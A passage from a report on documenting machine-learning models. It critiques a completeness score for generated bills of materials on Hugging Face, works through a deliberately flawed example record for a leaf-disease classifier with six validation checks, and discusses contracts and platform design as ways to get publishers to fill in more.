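| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

A 5% penalty lowers 57.0 to about 54.2, close to the reported average of 54.31, so most records seem to have had only the small penalty. The study's lowest score also fits this pattern. A record with the lowest observed share in every category would have 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, and 95% of that is 46.6, the reported minimum.

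The highest score was 68.7, which 269 models shared. Many of them were quantised copies of well-known language models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Some individual fields were much better documented than others:

| Field | Records with a value |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training dataset | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
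| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| Energy use | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metric | 0% |

The figures for licences and datasets are far higher than those for the Hub as a whole, probably because the study left out models that few people download.

Models with a dataset and a paper tend to have better records, as Erfan and colleagues conclude. When a model had both, 49% of the records included limitations, compared with 7% when it had neither. They also conclude that records are best when the model has a licence as well, but among models with a dataset and a paper, limitations appeared in 37% of the records with a licence and 84% of those without one. They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that a few publishers with a good template uploaded many of the models without a licence.

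### Why the score misleads

The score counts a field as present if it contains anything. Only 211 of the 97,940 records (0.22%) had a description that went beyond placeholder text, but descriptions scored 99.99%, which makes them look like the best-documented part of the Hub.

Nearly half the points depend little on the publisher's work. The generator fills in the four required fields, which give the format, its version and the bill's own identifying numbers, so a model with an almost empty page gets the same 20 points for them as a model with excellent documentation. In practice scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, and 54 out of 100 was an average score that did not mean the record was half complete.

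The weights are also odd. The metadata category has five fields for 20 points, so each is worth four. One of them is the model's degree of autonomy, which was missing from every record. The reported figures imply that a licence is worth 2.8 points and a link to a paper 2.5. The laboratory would therefore gain more points by classifying the autonomy of its leaf program than by including a licence that tells the seed company how it may use the program.

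The study's table has no fields for the model's dates (end of training, release, newest training data) or for its base model. If the laboratory deleted every date and all mention of the encoder from its record, the score would stay the same.

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and the evaluation metric, were empty in all 97,940 records. The generator most likely failed to find this information or had nowhere to put it. It isn't plausible that every publisher left it out, since most of the model cards that Mamirov and colleagues read covered evaluation metrics and mentioned out-of-scope uses.

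Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may influence which fields appear. The generator may also explain the placeholder descriptions, because it summarises descriptions only if the user turns that option on. The study is therefore good evidence of what this tool produced in 2026, but weaker evidence of what publishers wrote. Somebody would have to compare a random sample of the cards with the generated records to separate the two.

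### Checking the assembled record

Another checklist is FAIRshake's *FAIR for Machine Learning Models*, a set of 27 tests that are partly automatic and partly manual. They check, for example, whether a record includes a licence and describes the model's origins, training data and hyperparameters. Like the completeness score, such tests can pass a record full of false values, so a useful check has to compare the record with something else.

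Here is a draft of the leaf classifier's full record. It contains seven mistakes of kinds that a busy researcher could easily make.

```
name: Leaf disease classifier
version: 1.0
doi: leaf-v1
repository: plant-lab/leaf-classifier
commit: b04d
weights_file: model.safetensors
hash_algorithm: sha-256
hash_value: a85f
creator:
  name: Plant Laboratory, Example University
  identifier: ror:example-university
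uploader: plant-lab
record_author: orcid:example-researcher
parents:
  - repository: encoder-lab/image-encoder
    commit: 52d8
    relation: finetune
dates:
  training_data_oldest: 2018-05
  weights_changed: 2026-11-05
  released: 2026-04-20
  repository_created: 2026-04-14
  description_changed: 2026-11-05
  support_ends: none announced
  support_checked: 2026-11-05
training_data:
  - identifier: leaf-photographs
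    version: "1.2.0"
    role: fine-tuning
    photographs_used: 12000
    filtering: Removed 1,800 blurred or disputed photographs
    countries: [NL, BE]
    exact_locations: withheld
    reason: privacy of the farmers
task: image-classification
intended_use:
  - purpose: ex:disease-screening
    crops: [ex:tomato, ex:potato, ex:pepper]
    countries: [NL, BE]
excluded_use:
  - purpose: ex:spraying-decisions
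    reason: The model does not estimate how severe a disease is.
results:
  - test_photographs: 600
    accuracy: 0.96
publications:
  - doi: leaf-paper
    relation: describes
    model_version: "0.9"
licences:
  - covers: weights
    identifier: LicenseRef-leaf-research-only
    texts: [LICENSE]
    notices: [Copyright 2026 Example University]
  - covers: code
    identifier: Apache-2.0
    texts: [LICENSE-CODE]
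    notices: [Copyright 2026 Example University]
  - covers: training photographs
    identifier: CC-BY-NC-4.0
    texts: [LICENSE-PHOTOGRAPHS]
    notices: [Copyright 2018-2021 the photographers]
architecture:
  encoder_output_width: 768
  final_layer: dense
  outputs: 10
input:
  size: [224, 224]
  pixel_values: 0 to 1
training_stages:
  - loss: categorical cross-entropy
    optimiser: Adam
    learning_rate: 0.0001
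    schedule: linear decrease to zero
    batch_size: 64
    epochs: 20
    seed: 42
runs: 22
failed_runs: 0
failure: validation accuracy below 0.85
```

If the laboratory keeps this file in the repository, the `commit` line has to refer to the commit before the one that adds the file. The file can't contain the identifier of its own commit, because that identifier depends on the file's contents.

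The checks should run in the following order. The early ones are cheap, and the later ones need their results.

1. **Valid format.** Software reads the file and compares it with the schema. It finds that `version` is a number, because the quotation marks are missing. This looks harmless until the laboratory releases version 1.10, which a program would read as 1.1. The correct line is `version: "1.0"`.

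2. **Required fields.** Under the short list recommended earlier, a record needs the date of the newest training data, and the draft has only the oldest. The laboratory adds `training_data_newest: 2021-09`. At this step, a program should also reject placeholders such as "TODO" or a description that only repeats the model's name. It should accept "unknown" and "withheld", but count them separately.

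3. **Links that resolve.** A program opens every address. The encoder's page exists, and so does commit `52d8`. There is no dataset called `leaf-photographs`, because the laboratory left out the name of its account, so the entry becomes `plant-lab/leaf-photographs`. Somebody should also glance at each target, since a working link can lead to the wrong model, as it did for the eight models that named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent.

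4. **Agreement between the record and the files.** The hash of the weights file matches. The header of that file lists a final layer with 12 rows of 768 weights, so the model has 12 outputs and the draft's figure of 10 is wrong. The researcher had copied it from the paper, which describes the prototype. If the parent's weights are public, this is also the time to measure how far they are from the model's own.

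5. **Plausible dates.** The weights of version 1.0 can't have changed in November if the laboratory released that version in April. The researcher took the date from the repository's last modification. The training log gives 16 March 2026, and the newest data, the end of training and the release are then in the right order. The encoder's release in June 2023 also comes before the fine-tuning, as it should.

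6. **A licence consistent with the lineage.** Software collects the licences of the encoder and the photographs and compares them with the licence on the weights. The draft leaves out the encoder's terms. The identifier should end in `AND Apache-2.0`, with the encoder's licence text and copyright notice beside the laboratory's own. The research-only terms fit the non-commercial photographs. If the weights had an MIT label, the program should flag a possible conflict and leave the decision to a person.

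None of the six checks catches the seventh mistake. The accuracy of 0.96 also belongs to the prototype, and version 1.0 reached only 0.92. Nothing in the files contradicts the higher figure, so somebody has to run the model again to find the error. A test on 100 photographs might not be enough to distinguish the two figures. If the classifier got 92 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 97%, which includes both. With the same accuracy on all 600 test photographs, the interval would be about 90% to 94%, which excludes 96%.

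The date check has a similar weakness, because it would accept either September 2020 or September 2021 as the date of the newest photograph. The best evidence for such values is a source that wasn't created for the record, such as a camera's date stamp or a training log.

The staff of a large catalogue can't check every record this thoroughly. They can run the first three checks on each upload, compare hashes and layer shapes whenever the weights change, and examine a random sample by hand. If they check 300 records against independent evidence and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the catalogue's records are wrong. In practice, finding a few mistakes is more useful because it shows which fields need a better form.

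### Getting publishers to fill in more

Buyers can ask for records in their contracts. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the US government and other large customers should do this in stages. Suppliers would first have to keep an inventory of the models, data and software in their products and answer questions about it. They would have to provide a full bill of materials once industry and government had agreed on its fields. The payment card industry offers a precedent. Its security standard requires companies to list the software components they use but doesn't prescribe a format.

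The staged approach tries to avoid two problems. If every customer demanded a different list of fields, suppliers would have to map the same facts to each list and would probably lobby against the idea. If experts agreed on a list that no customer wanted, few companies would use it. The memo's sample law gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum fields, then 180 days to start writing them into procurement rules, or about two years in total.

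Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields. Many match the short list in this report, including the model's version, lineage and licence. But none gives the model's date, and the field for a dataset's date can hold a version number instead, so a supplier could fill in all 21 and still leave the seed company unable to tell how old the model is. Friedman and Leiserson also leave intended use for later, because nobody has agreed on standard terms for it.

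They expect the largest developers to keep withholding the origins of their training data, but think records should still include a field for it and mark each gap as a "known unknown". This puts mild pressure on suppliers, because a buyer who sees "withheld" in one record and a full answer in another has a reason to prefer the second.

Contracts also give suppliers a reason to be accurate. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between a product and its bill of materials can itself be a breach of contract. But this could also make suppliers cautious enough to write vague entries, which are harder to prove wrong than precise ones. A contract should therefore require precise values for anything that software can read or log, since suppliers have little excuse for being vague about those.

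None of this applies to a student who shares a model for free. For public models, the most promising approach is to reduce the work of filling in the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues attribute low adoption partly to the effort of maintaining bills of materials by hand, and cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. Automatic logging avoids both problems, because a tool such as the one in the Transformers library records the training settings whether or not the publisher has thought about documentation.

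A site's conventions also affect what publishers include, as the gap in licence texts between GitHub and the Hub suggests. If the Hub's upload form had fields for the licence text, the base model and the date of the newest training data, and filled in what it could find, more publishers would probably supply this information.

Showing a completeness score beside each model would be riskier, because publishers would soon learn that placeholder text earns the same points as a real answer. A site could instead reward publishers for good records by showing which values have passed a check, with labels such as "hash matches" or "parent confirmed". It could also rank models higher in searches by date or licence when those fields are reliable.
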